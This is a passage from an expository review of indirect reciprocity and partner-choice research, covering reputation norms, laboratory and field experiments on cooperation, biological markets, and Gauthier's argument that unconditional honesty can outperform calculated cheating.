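Michel-Mata and colleagues tested this strategy against unconditional cooperators and defectors, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and 2% errors in both acting and judging. It was stable under image scoring and stern judging, and donors helped in more than 99.8% of meetings. Under private stern judging, it had to be fairly common before it could spread. When the number of observations could evolve, players generally settled on the smallest number above one, even though making more observations carried no penalty.

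Tolerance also protects people who cheat occasionally. A man who wrongs one partner in five would have a bad reputation with 20% of observers who watch a single act, but with only 4% of those who watch two acts and forgive one offence. This helps selective cheats, who already avoid cheating when they are likely to be caught.

Graded scores work in a similar way, since one misjudged act changes a person's score slightly instead of switching their label from good to bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that such scores can keep cooperation stable where the usual two labels cannot.

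A team led by the social psychologist Yukari Jessica Tham proposed a simpler mechanism (Kobe University, 2026). Observers update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor, judging someone who receives help as good and someone who doesn't as bad. The team searched more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative. All 61 included some judgement of the recipient.

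Among the four friends, this mechanism restores agreement by spreading Finn's error. Dora and Gita conclude from Finn's refusal that Emil must be bad, although Emil did nothing wrong. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says that researchers don't yet know whether people really form reputations this way. If they do, a scrupulous agent's reputation would depend partly on how others choose to treat her.

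### Unseen acts, forgotten records and punishment

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, return to public assessment and separate two ways information can be missing. In one, observers see only some acts, and a donor whose act goes unseen keeps her old reputation. This doesn't change the conditions for cooperation, because two effects cancel exactly. If observers miss half of all acts, a refusal is half as likely to ruin a donor's reputation, but a ruined reputation lasts twice as long.

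In the accounting condition p × a × L > g, p falls and L rises by the same factor. The result depends on players interacting for a very long time and on acts going unseen at random. It does not protect against an agent that can tell in advance when nobody is watching and cheats only then.

In the other case, people lose track of someone's reputation, and donors treat that person as a stranger. Cooperative donors must then help strangers, so a person with a bad reputation loses help only when the donor knows that reputation. If donors know it with probability q, cooperation requires b/c > 1/q, which is equivalent to Nowak's condition q > c/b.

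Harsher treatment of cheats can make up for poor recognition. Kim and Murase add a third act, costly punishment, in which a donor gives up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.25. A bad reputation lowers its owner's payoff by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, which is too little to make helping worthwhile. If donors also punish cheats with β = 2, the average loss rises to 0.25 × (3 + 2) = 1.25, and cooperation can be stable as long as α is also below 1.25. Because almost everyone is in good standing, donors rarely have to punish, and the population loses almost nothing. Earlier work found punishment much less useful where reputations were inaccurate, since donors then punished more often and left everyone worse off.

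Agents with certain scruples fare worse under these norms than under stern judging. Punishing a cheat takes effort and refusing to help him takes none, so donors will punish only if merely refusing would ruin their own reputation. An agent who is willing to withhold help from a cheat but not to harm him would therefore lose her good reputation.

### Groups

Withholding help is also a less targeted punishment in a group, because it reduces every member's payoff. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a public goods game in which each player can pay 1 into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor R and divides it equally among all players, whether they paid or not. In groups of three with R = 2, they found 656 stable combinations of an assessment rule and a cooperative strategy. At R = 1.1, where cooperation produces only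 a small surplus, 128 were left.

All 128 rules follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both partners are good, and a good player contributes nothing when exactly one of them is bad. This stops a free-rider from profiting, but it also unfairly deprives the good partner. A player who keeps contributing for that partner's sake may lose her good reputation, depending on the rule.

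When people interact in pairs, the population settles at the same level of good reputations wherever it starts. In groups, however, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. If too few people start in good standing, players with bad reputations rarely find a group in which they can redeem themselves. Eventually almost everyone has a bad reputation and hardly anyone contributes.

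## Experiments on indirect reciprocity with people

Models of indirect reciprocity assume that people check a stranger's record before deciding whether to help. Around 2000, biologists and economists began testing this by having students play the donation game for money. *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) describes one of the first tests, and *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) later reviewed it. Eighty Swiss students played under pseudonyms in groups of ten. A donor could pay 2 francs to give another player 4, and the experimenters told everyone that the recipient could not repay the donor. Each student was donor and recipient once per round for six rounds, and donors saw all the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than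 those who got nothing.

In *Social status and group norms* (2006), Seinen and Schram used a similar game in which donors saw the recipient's last six decisions. Many donors responded to the recipient's record, but many also considered their own score. The same players met repeatedly in random order, so some of the help may have been direct reciprocity. The experimenters tried to prevent this by leading players to believe that the group was twice its real size.

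Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, avoided the problem by never pairing the same two people twice. Each of their 192 American students played 14 rounds, seven as a donor. A donor could keep a sum of money (25 cents for half the students, 75 cents for the rest) or give it up so that the recipient got $1.25. One group of donors knew nothing about the recipient. A second group knew what the recipient had done the last time he was a donor. A third group also knew what his partner in that round had done when last a donor. The table shows how often donors gave.

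| What the donor knew | Giving costs 25 cents | Giving costs 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
| Recipient's last act: he gave | 69% | 43% |
| Recipient's last act: he kept the money | 58% | 30% |
| Last act and whom he faced: he gave | 90% | 60% |
| Last act and whom he faced: he kept the money | 57% | 31% |

Nowak's condition q > c/b implies that nobody should give when records are unknown, yet three quarters of donors gave when it cost them 25 cents. Reputation mattered more when giving was expensive. At 25 cents, knowing only the recipient's last act did not clearly increase giving. At 75 cents, donors gave more in both sessions where they knew the recipient's last act than in either session where they knew nothing, and they gave the most in the sessions with the fullest information.

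### When nobody keeps score

In most of these games, a donor who helps someone with a good record also improves her own, so an observer can't tell whether she is rewarding him or building her reputation. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) separated the two motives by letting only half the players build a reputation at any time.

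Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. A donor who helped lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. Each student had a public score for either the first or the last 40 rounds, and everyone knew this in advance. The score showed how often she had helped in her last five turns as a donor. During her other 40 rounds, future donors would never learn what she had done.

Donors with public scores helped recipients with public scores 74% of the time, while donors with private scores helped them 37% of the time. When the recipient's score was private, the figures were 69% and 32%. So donors helped about half as often when helping couldn't improve their reputation. Donors with private scores still helped more often when the recipient had a better record, which shows that some people reward good conduct without expecting anything in return. But they may have wanted to look good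 to the experimenter, who could still see their choices.

The students differed widely, which the averages don't show. Twenty of the 80 never helped while their scores were private, but helped several times while their scores were public. They resemble the selective cheat, who behaves well only when others will find out. Donors who saw these students' public scores had no way of knowing how the students behaved in private.

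Milinski describes a related experiment by Dirk Semmann and colleagues, who gave each player two pseudonyms for a public goods game. Only one of them carried over to a donation game, where other players could reward good behaviour. Players contributed much more under that name.

Being seen has a weaker effect in research on generosity as a whole. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* found a small positive effect on helpful behaviour. Some of the studies it covered used subtle manipulations, such as a word task that put people in a public or private frame of mind, but the effect was only slightly larger when people were actually observed. The students in Zurich may have reacted more strongly because a good score earned them money.

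### What a good record was worth

Engelmann and Fischbacher also calculated how much a player would earn by maintaining each public score. We can work out from these earnings how often donors helped players with each score, because players were donors and recipients equally often.

| Times helped in last five turns as donor | Chance of receiving help as recipient | Average net gain per round, in points |
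|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

Players gained more from a good reputation than they gave up to earn it, but going from good to perfect lost them points. Those who helped every time instead of four times out of five gave up another 0.6 points per round and received only about 0.1 points' worth of extra help. Four was the most profitable score in all five sessions and the most common public score, while the most common private score was zero.

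Players who helped consistently for moral reasons would have done badly. The highest earners were students who helped much more when their scores were public and paid little attention to the recipient's record. They earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Students who rewarded good records and changed their behaviour little or not at all when their scores were private earned only 0.69 times the average, 44% less than the highest earners. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because players who help in private lose points and build no reputation.

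Leimar and Hammerstein predicted that players who care only about their own score would invade a population of discriminators. Engelmann and Fischbacher found that such players existed and did well, and concluded that they would eventually undermine cooperation if strategies spread according to their earnings. However, eight of the 20 students who helped only in public favoured recipients with better records, so they also gave others a reason to behave well.

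Bolton and colleagues found that donors recovered most of what they gave up. An additional gift would have cost the donor 50 cents on average without any repayment, but its net cost was about 9 cents. Reputation can't explain all of the difference, because the 9-cent average includes the sessions in which donors knew nothing about recipients. Together, players earned 2.65 times what they would have earned if nobody had given. But in every version of the game, those who gave more tended to earn less, and about 12% of players would have been better off if nobody had given.

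In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009), donors could help a stranger, do nothing or pay to harm him. Generosity to strangers was profitable only if players could punish those who were unhelpful. An agent that won't harm anyone would therefore need others to punish unhelpful players for its own generosity to be profitable.

### Image scoring or good standing

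In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tested whether people excuse a justified refusal, as the standing rule requires, or count every refusal against the donor, as in image scoring. They added a seventh player to each of 23 groups of six students and secretly told that player to refuse everyone. Other players eventually refused to help this person.

Players who refused to help the uncooperative player were then refused help themselves almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They seemed to expect this, because they made up for it by refusing other people less often. In 12 of the groups, the experimenters displayed extra information about whom each player had refused, but this had no obvious effect. Milinski thinks this is because everyone had already watched all the earlier rounds.

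Bolton and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Donors gave more when they knew whom the recipient had last faced, which suggests that they used the information. But it mainly helped recipients who had given, especially to another giver, and did little for those who had refused. When giving cost 25 cents, donors gave to 75% of recipients whose refusal was justified and 50% of those whose refusal was not. At 75 cents, the figures were 32% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

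Milinski thinks people use the simpler rule because an observer who uses standing can't judge a refusal if information about earlier rounds is missing. Gaps affect an image score much less. A woman with 15 more helpful acts than refusals still has a good record if an observer has missed two or three of her acts. Milinski suggests that standing may have failed too often in the past, though the experiment can't show how the habit of using image scores arose.

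People may also find the extra information too much trouble. Ule and colleagues let donors pay a small fee to find out whom the recipient had helped or refused. Some players who helped selectively considered only what the recipient had done, and about half as many also considered whom he had done it to.

Image scoring penalizes justified refusals less when observers don't require a perfect record. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's game, a player could refuse to help a defector once in every five turns and still have the most profitable score. She would fall below that score only if she met defectors often.

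### Neither good nor bad

More recent experiments have asked people to rate donors rather than play the game. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, recruited three separate samples of 200 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In one scenario, a restaurant worker asks her colleague Bob to take over her night shift. Some versions described her as hard-working and always willing to cover for colleagues, and others as someone who often skipped shifts for selfish reasons.

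Participants rated Bob on a scale from 3 to 15. If he refused to help the selfish colleague, his median rating was 9, the midpoint. If he refused the helpful one, it was 6. Helping either colleague earned him a good rating, 12 or 13. A second everyday scenario produced the same medians, and in a third, based on the donation game, justified refusals again received 9. Ratings of justified refusals clustered around the midpoint instead of splitting between people who excused Bob and people who condemned him, so most participants seem to have withheld judgement.

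A follow-up, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, used good, neutral and bad reputations. Helping generally moved a donor up one level and refusing moved her down one, but refusing someone with a bad reputation did not change her level. Under this rule, a trader with a good reputation can turn away a swindler without lowering her own reputation. A newcomer with no reputation could still move up a level by helping him.

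Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, found similar judgements in a preregistered experiment with 604 people in Japan. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a donor about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, and they considered the justified refusal roughly neutral. Their ratings of donors who helped good recipients and donors who helped bad ones differed by only 4 points.

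Yet when participants were asked whom they would help, they were more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to donors who had refused a bad one. This contradicts their own ratings and every norm that theorists expect to sustain cooperation. Tateishi and Imada had no clear explanation and called for a replication, ideally with real money. Until the study is replicated, ratings are weak evidence about whom people would actually reward.

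Tateishi and Imada also reviewed earlier experiments on justified refusals, but the designs varied too much for them to explain why the results conflicted. One possible explanation is that people who only rate others have more attention to spare than people who are also playing, as Milinski's students were.

### Sign-up sheets in California

Erez Yoeli and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory with the help of a California electricity company. In *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), they invited residents of 15 housing associations to join a programme that prevents blackouts. Volunteers let the company turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand was unusually high. Everyone benefits from a more reliable grid, but only the volunteers put up with the heat.

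Residents signed up on sheets posted in a shared area, usually next to the mailboxes. On some sheets they wrote their name and flat number, and on others only a code that neighbours couldn't identify. Among 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up on the anonymous sheets and 8.8% on the named ones. The effect of using named sheets was nearly seven times that of a $25 payment, which the company had expected to work better.

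The increase was concentrated where neighbours' opinions were likely to matter most.

| | Anonymous sheet | Named sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Flats | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Owners are likely to stay longer than renters, so they have more to lose from a bad reputation. But owners also differ from renters in other ways, and the researchers could control for only some of them.

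Another 1,005 residents received invitations that didn't mention any benefit to the public. Among them, named sheets raised enrolment only from 6.1% to 8.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that visibility works when people see participation as a contribution to others. However, enrolment on named sheets was almost the same with both invitations. The effect shrank because more people signed up anonymously when the invitation left out the public benefit, and a concern for reputation doesn't obviously explain that.

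The experiment shows that people behave better when their neighbours can see them. Nobody measured how volunteers and non-volunteers fared afterwards, so it doesn't show that the neighbours repaid them. *Helping in humans and other animals*, a review, criticizes a prominent field study for treating concern about reputation as proof of indirect reciprocity, and notes that there is little real-world evidence that people voluntarily reward those with good reputations.

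Such rewards may also depend on local norms. Yoeli and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which American students contributed generously to a common pool when partners in a second game could see their contributions. The same design had no such effect in Romania, where students didn't penalise those who had contributed nothing.

### Generosity and restraint

Almost all these experiments measured generosity, not refusal to lie or steal. The public goods games come closer to measuring cheating, because players who contribute nothing still take a share of what others paid in, but players still couldn't deceive a partner or take his property. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* is an exception, because its participants could take money from one another.

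Bolton and colleagues cite a closer match from history, the economist Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, an eleventh-century group of Mediterranean merchants who relied on agents overseas. The merchants exchanged letters about their agents' honesty and agreed never to hire one who had cheated a member. They also had a version of the justified refusal. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents who cheated him did not count as cheats. An agent who refused to cheat anyone would have given up that profit without improving his reputation.

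## Partner choice and the competition to be picked

A Maghribi merchant dealt with a cheating agent by hiring someone else. He lost little by switching as long as other agents wanted the work. A merchant with only one agent to choose from would have had to put up with the cheating or find some way to stop it.

Most early theories of cooperation dealt with people in the second merchant's position. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, call these theories "partner control models without outside options". The victim of a cheat can stop cooperating until he improves, or give up something to harm him, so she loses either way. If a round of cooperation is worth b − c = 2 to her, she loses 6 by stopping for three rounds. If she can move to an equally good partner, she loses only what it takes to find one, and the cheat loses a partner.

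Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) explain in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* that an agent who stays with her partner also gives up what she could earn with the best other partner willing to have her. She may therefore do better to leave even an honest partner, and she has a reason to keep her own record attractive.

Hammerstein and Noë see partner choice as an extension of partner control, because deserting a cheat hurts it much as withdrawing cooperation does. They find few convincing examples in nature of cooperation that rests on repeated games alone. They see growing support for models with partner choice, though they helped to found that line of research.

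Freedom to switch partners can also help cheats, because a cheat can move to a new victim before the old one retaliates. Leaving a cheat therefore harms him most when potential partners know his record, or when he needs a long time to find a new one.

### Biological markets

The comparison with trade comes from Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*. They illustrate it with an imaginary snake and bird. The snake guards a nest in the desert, and the bird lays its eggs there and shades the nest with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place in the nest can raise six young, but growing a short tail reduces that number by one and growing a long tail reduces it by three. The bird has to grow its tail before the snake decides whether to let it in.

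If only one bird applies, it grows a short tail. The snake would prefer a long tail but gains from accepting the bird either way, so the bird keeps five young instead of three.

Now suppose two birds apply for the one place. The snake takes the bird with the longer tail and picks at random if the tails are equal. The table shows a bird's average payoff.

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
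|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | 2 | −1 |
| **Long tail** | 3 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so the birds are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each does better with a long tail whatever the other does. Growing a long tail is therefore the selfish move, but it is also generous to the snake, which benefits from the shade.

The snake now raises six young instead of four, while the birds average zero instead of two. Competition makes suppliers more generous, but the choosers get the gain. Likewise, an honest plumber may earn no more than her equally honest competitors, since her honesty only keeps her from losing work to them.

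In a larger market, the result depends on supply and demand. If almost every supplier finds a partner anyway, extra effort isn't worthwhile. Noë and Hammerstein calculate roughly how many suppliers per chooser there must be before low effort stops being stable. If a partnership is worth 6 to a supplier, and low effort subtracts 1 from that while high effort subtracts 3, the threshold is (6 − 1)/(6 − 3), or about 1.7 suppliers per chooser.

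This assumes that choosers can easily compare several offers. If each comparison is difficult, a population can remain stuck with undemanding choosers and low-effort suppliers, even when suppliers are plentiful. A better arrangement may also be stable once the population reaches it.

A male scorpionfly brings the female an insect to eat, and catching a large one puts him at greater risk of flying into a spider's web. Females reject males with small prey when many males are offering food, but accept any prey when few are.

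Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of their model. In it, the snake can see the bird's tail, and the bird can't shorten it after moving in. The model therefore explains how much a supplier offers, but not whether a supplier will deliver what it offered when its work is hard to inspect.

### Choosiness and cooperation evolve together

Being choosy takes time and effort, so the evolution of choosiness also needs explaining. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated a population in which choosiness and cooperativeness evolve at the same time. Each individual inherits a level of cooperativeness and a minimum level it will accept in a partner (MindBlog, *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, 2008).

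Pairs play repeated rounds. A player does best if its partner makes most of the effort. After each round, either player can leave, and both then get new partners at random. Finding a new partner reduces a player's payoff, so a player whose partners keep leaving loses payoff each time.

Suppose a partner contributes 1 per round, the average newcomer contributes 3, and searching for a newcomer lowers an agent's payoff by 5. Switching gains the agent 2 per round on average, so it is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain. Lifespan therefore matters, and Yam reports in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that choosiness and cooperation rose together when individuals played many rounds.

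Choosiness and cooperativeness each make the other more advantageous. Where many individuals are choosy, an uncooperative one keeps losing partners, so cooperativeness spreads. As more cooperative partners become available, a choosy individual is more likely to find one, so choosiness spreads too. The process depends on differences between individuals, because a chooser gains nothing by replacing one partner with an identical one. Noë and Hammerstein ensured such differences in their market model by giving low-effort suppliers a small chance of producing something valuable.

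In McNamara and colleagues' simulations, individuals don't adjust their cooperativeness to their partner's behaviour, so none of them cheat selectively. A stingy individual is stingy with everyone, so its partners soon find out what it is like.

### Choosing whom to help

In those two models, the chooser expects to gain from the partner it picks. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) asked what happens in image scoring if donors, who still give something up, can choose whom to help.

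His players lived in groups of 100, and helping took 1 from the donor and gave 2 to the recipient. A player's score was 1 if she had helped on her last turn as a donor, −1 if she had refused, and 0 if she had not yet had a turn. The strategies ranged from unconditional cooperators to defectors, with two kinds of discriminator in between. A donor who could choose her recipient rejected candidates until she found one with a positive score. If she found none after looking through roughly the whole group, she took the last candidate and followed her usual strategy.

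| Version of the model | How often donors helped |
|---|---|
| Image scoring, random recipients | 52% |
| Good standing, random recipients | 85% |
| Image scoring, chosen recipients | 96% |
| Good standing, chosen recipients | 96% |
| Image scoring, chosen recipients, groups of 10 | 95% |
| Image scoring, chosen recipients, groups of 4 | 71% |

When recipients are assigned at random, a discriminator who meets a defector must either help him or damage her own score. A donor who can choose her recipient keeps her score high by helping someone else. The average score of those who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92 when donors could choose. Because these donors hardly ever have to refuse anyone, observers no longer need to work out which refusals were justified, so the more demanding standing rule adds almost nothing.

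Cooperation reached the same level when every player began as a defector. It was also 96% when players had only about one turn as donor and one as recipient in their lives, which rules out direct reciprocity as the explanation.

In another set of simulations, Roberts let choosiness evolve separately from the willingness to help. Only about half the players became choosy, and donors helped 88% of the time, with occasional invasions by defectors. Partner choice lets discriminators protect their scores, but it doesn't give every donor a reason to discriminate. A donor's score rises to 1 whoever she helps, so an unconditional cooperator gains nothing by looking for a deserving recipient and can leave that work to others. This is a milder version of Leimar and Hammerstein's objection.

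A donor who keeps searching can also lose her turn. When each rejection of a candidate halved the donor's chance of playing, 43% of players were still choosy and donors helped 80% of the time. When each rejection cut that chance by 90%, 37% of players were choosy and donors helped 72% of the time.

Roberts divided his population among 100 islands, and most offspring stayed on their parents' island. This structure can favour image scoring by itself, but the simulations with random recipients used the same islands and reached only 52%, so partner choice explains most of the improvement.

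### Acting where knowledge is best

Partner choice also changes how much people need to know. In Nowak's condition q > c/b, q is the chance that a donor knows the reputation of whoever she happens to meet. Roberts argues that a donor who can choose isn't limited to this average chance, because she can deal with the people she knows most about.

The tow in the earlier example required q to be above 0.8. A driver who knows the records of only one person in five knows too little if she meets stranded motorists at random, and would give a defector the benefit of the doubt 80% of the time. But if ten members of a motoring club ask for a tow and she has time for one, the chance that she knows at least one of their records is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If that person has a good record, she can help him and leave the rest to drivers who know them. A defector gets a tow from her only if she can't find anyone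 she knows to be reliable.

Choosers pass over strangers as well as known cheats, so a cheat gains less by hiding his record, but honest strangers suffer too. In Roberts's model, a newcomer can improve her score by helping someone, even if nobody has picked her. A new trader may not have that opportunity, because she can't show that she delivers honest goods until somebody buys from her.

### Do people compete to be picked?

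If people prefer generous partners, those who want to be picked should try to be more generous than their rivals, which researchers call competitive altruism. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) tested this with pairs of adults who could each give away up to $10, which the experimenters doubled. One of the two then played again with a third person, who either knew nothing about the earlier gifts, knew about them but got a partner at random, or knew about them and chose her partner. People gave most when she could choose, so being watched did not explain the whole increase.

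Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts also found in 2010 that people gave more when others could choose them than when others merely saw their gifts. They concluded that cooperators benefit through partner choice. Their later study, *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, compared partner choice with indirect reciprocity in the same social dilemma and supported partner choice as another way to sustain cooperation. In *Children engage in competitive altruism*, eight-year-olds shared more when they knew that one child would be picked for a later game. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* found more cooperation when players who exchanged gossip could be selected.

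A much larger experiment did not find the extra increase. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, recruited 2,253 people online. One player divided 50 cents with a passive recipient, either equally or unfairly. A third party had her own 50 cents and could spend up to 45 cents responding to an unfair split. Some third parties could compensate the victim, and others could reduce the unfair player's earnings.

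The third party might then play a trust game with a bystander, who had 30 cents. The experimenters tripled whatever the bystander sent, and the third party decided how much to return. As in the 2007 study, bystanders either knew nothing, knew what the third party had spent, or knew this and could also choose between two third parties.

Third parties spent about 5 cents more if a bystander would see their decision, and about 8 cents more if the bystander would also choose a partner. The additional 3 cents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

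The bystanders nonetheless clearly preferred helpers. When the two candidates had spent different amounts on helping, bystanders chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. They chose the heavier punisher only 36 times out of 56. Their preference was sensible, because third parties who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy in the trust game, while failing to punish was a much weaker sign of untrustworthiness. An agent that refuses to harm others may therefore lose little by not punishing, if it can show its good intentions by helping.

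Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the reward for being picked was too uncertain for players to compete for it. In the earlier experiments, a chosen player received new money to play with, while a bystander in the trust game could send nothing. But bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which was tripled to 54, and third parties returned a third of that. They kept about 36 cents, more than twice the average of 16 cents they spent on helping. Perhaps players didn't anticipate this. About a third of those in the third-party role got at least one question about their incentives wrong, although excluding them did not change the result.

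So people strongly prefer generous partners, but they don't always compete to be picked. Choosers also care about more than wealth. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, asked participants to choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. Participants favoured the fair partner, especially when the partners' wealth was likely to change.

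### Chimpanzees with grapes

Suppliers can compete without any concern for their reputation. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, gave chimpanzees eight grapes to divide. A proposer used a stick to push some of the grapes towards a responder. If the responder accepted the offer, the proposer ate the rest. In the competitive version, two proposers made offers and the responder could accept only one, so the other proposer got nothing.

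Responders took the larger offer in 88% of these trials. Competing proposers had a 57% chance of offering more at the end of a session than at the beginning, compared with 37% for proposers without a rival. Competing proposers raised their next offer about half the time after a rejection, but only 29% of the time after an acceptance. Some also reacted to a rival's last offer, outbidding it when it was low.

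But competition did not make the chimpanzees more generous overall. Competing proposers started lower, at 2.3 grapes instead of 3.5, and the average offer was about 2.5 grapes with a rival and 3 without one. The experiment involved only seven chimpanzees. It also resembles an auction more than a test of reputation, because the responder took the better of two offers in front of her.

### When partners can easily leave

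Arai and colleagues studied whether people treat a partner differently if they think others can easily find someone new. They recruited 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan for a trust game in which the sender could also spend 10 points to deduct 30 from a partner who returned too little. A computer secretly played the partner. Half the participants learned in advance that they could change partners after two rounds.

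Participants also answered questions about how easily people around them could form new relationships, which psychologists call relational mobility. In both countries, those who thought it was easy returned more points and punished less. Participants noticed whether the experiment allowed switching, but their behaviour depended on how they saw their own society. The result is harder to interpret because people who see others as mobile may differ in other ways. The points also represented imaginary money.

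The effect of punishment is clearer, because the computer decided at random whether to punish participants who returned less than half. Among those who could switch, 54% of the punished participants wanted a new partner, compared with 31% of those who also returned less than half but were not punished. The gap was wider among participants who returned 40%, an amount that left both sides better off and with almost equal earnings. Of these, 73% wanted to leave if they were punished, compared with about 30% if they were not. Punishment can therefore drive away a partner worth keeping when that partner is free to leave.

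### Help that nobody sees

Partner choice rewards agents for what choosers can observe. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, shows that partner choice can also weaken a selfish reason for helping in private. An agent has a stake in a partner if it would lose something by the partner's death, illness or bankruptcy. The agent may then benefit from protecting the partner, even if the partner never finds out. But the easier the partner is to replace, the less the agent would lose, and the less reason it has to help unobserved.

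Suppose Ines and Karl run neighbouring market stalls and exchange favours worth b − c = 2 to each of them per round. Karl has a chance w = 0.5 of still being in business after each round, so the partnership is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) = 4 to Ines. If Karl's van breaks down and Ines anonymously pays for the repair, his chance of staying in business after this round rises by Δw = 0.25.

With nobody to replace Karl, the repair is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to Ines. Now suppose that Lena could take his place with probability f if he closed. Ines then loses less by his closing, and should pay for the repair only if it costs less than

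**(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w)**

If Karl and Lena can see what Ines does, she has much more to lose. Suppose both would stop cooperating with her for good if she didn't help. The table shows the most she should be willing to give up to help.

| Chance that Lena could replace Karl | Nobody sees | Karl and Lena see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

As Karl becomes easier to replace, Ines has less reason to save him and more reason to impress Lena. If Lena is certain to be available, Ines should help Karl only in public, and help him a great deal there.

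Being able to replace Karl makes Ines more willing to help him in public only if observers hold a failure to help against her often enough, which with these numbers means more than half the time. If they are more lenient, being able to replace him makes her less willing to help him even in public.

Barclay cites his experiments with a colleague, in which people paid anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game but were less willing to do so when a good replacement was available. He also cites a survey in the United States and Japan that linked relational mobility to trust in people generally but not to intimacy with friends, and calls this tentative support. Noë and Hammerstein describe a harsher case among ants that protect sap-sucking insects in return for their sugary waste. When a researcher gave the ants a better source of sugar, they began to eat the insects.

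The same reasoning applies to harming a partner. If Ines could profit by secretly selling Karl faulty equipment, the risk of putting him out of business would deter her only if she needed him. With many replacements and no witnesses, she could cheat him and move on. A large choice of partners can therefore help a selective cheat, who is generous only when others can see it. A scrupulous agent in the same market would refuse the sale and forgo the profit.

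Having many partners doesn't always have this effect, because a new partner may join the old one instead of replacing them. If Ines has time to work with both Karl and Lena, she still loses 4 when Karl closes, and she has more to gain from Lena's good opinion. Barclay finds that choice is better for cooperation when agents can keep several partners at once. More observers also strengthen the incentive to help in public.

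Choosers would do better with someone who looks after partners in private. They may learn of such help by accident, or notice commitments that make it hard for someone to leave, such as a contract or a shared home. Barclay suggests they might also look at how an agent's other partners are doing. If Ines's partners stay in business more often than her visible favours would explain, she is probably helping them when nobody is looking. If they keep going bankrupt, she may be neglecting or cheating them. Whether people judge one another this way is an open question.

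## Why unconditional honesty can pay more than calculation

The benefits of a good reputation go to anyone who looks honest, so cheating whenever it is safe would seem to be the most profitable policy. The phone seller's rival cheated only in the four sales that nobody could trace and came out 800 euros ahead of her.

Their customers would like to tell them apart. Suppose each seller sells 200 phones a year, and a worn battery costs a buyer 300 euros in money and trouble. Someone who buys from the rival has a 2% chance of getting one of the four bad phones, an expected loss of 6 euros, so he should be willing to pay up to 6 euros more to a seller he knows would never cheat. If buyers can recognise that she won't cheat even when nobody is watching, she can charge 5 euros more, earn an extra 1,000 euros a year and overtake her rival.

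### Constrained maximisation

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an egoist should, in his own interest, stop being one. An egoist makes the best choice for himself in every situation he meets, but his way of choosing also affects which situations he meets. People who can tell that he will defect when it benefits him won't cooperate with him.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares an egoist with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate and defects if she expects defection. He calls her policy constrained maximisation. When she meets an egoist and recognises him, she does as well as he does. When she meets someone like herself, both cooperate, and each earns 2 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. She gives up the 3 she could have earned by exploiting her partner, but an egoist whom others recognise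 never gets that chance and earns 0.

Gauthier's argument does not depend on protecting a reputation. He says it would hold even if each person faced only one such dilemma in her life, as long as the two people involved could read each other's dispositions beforehand.

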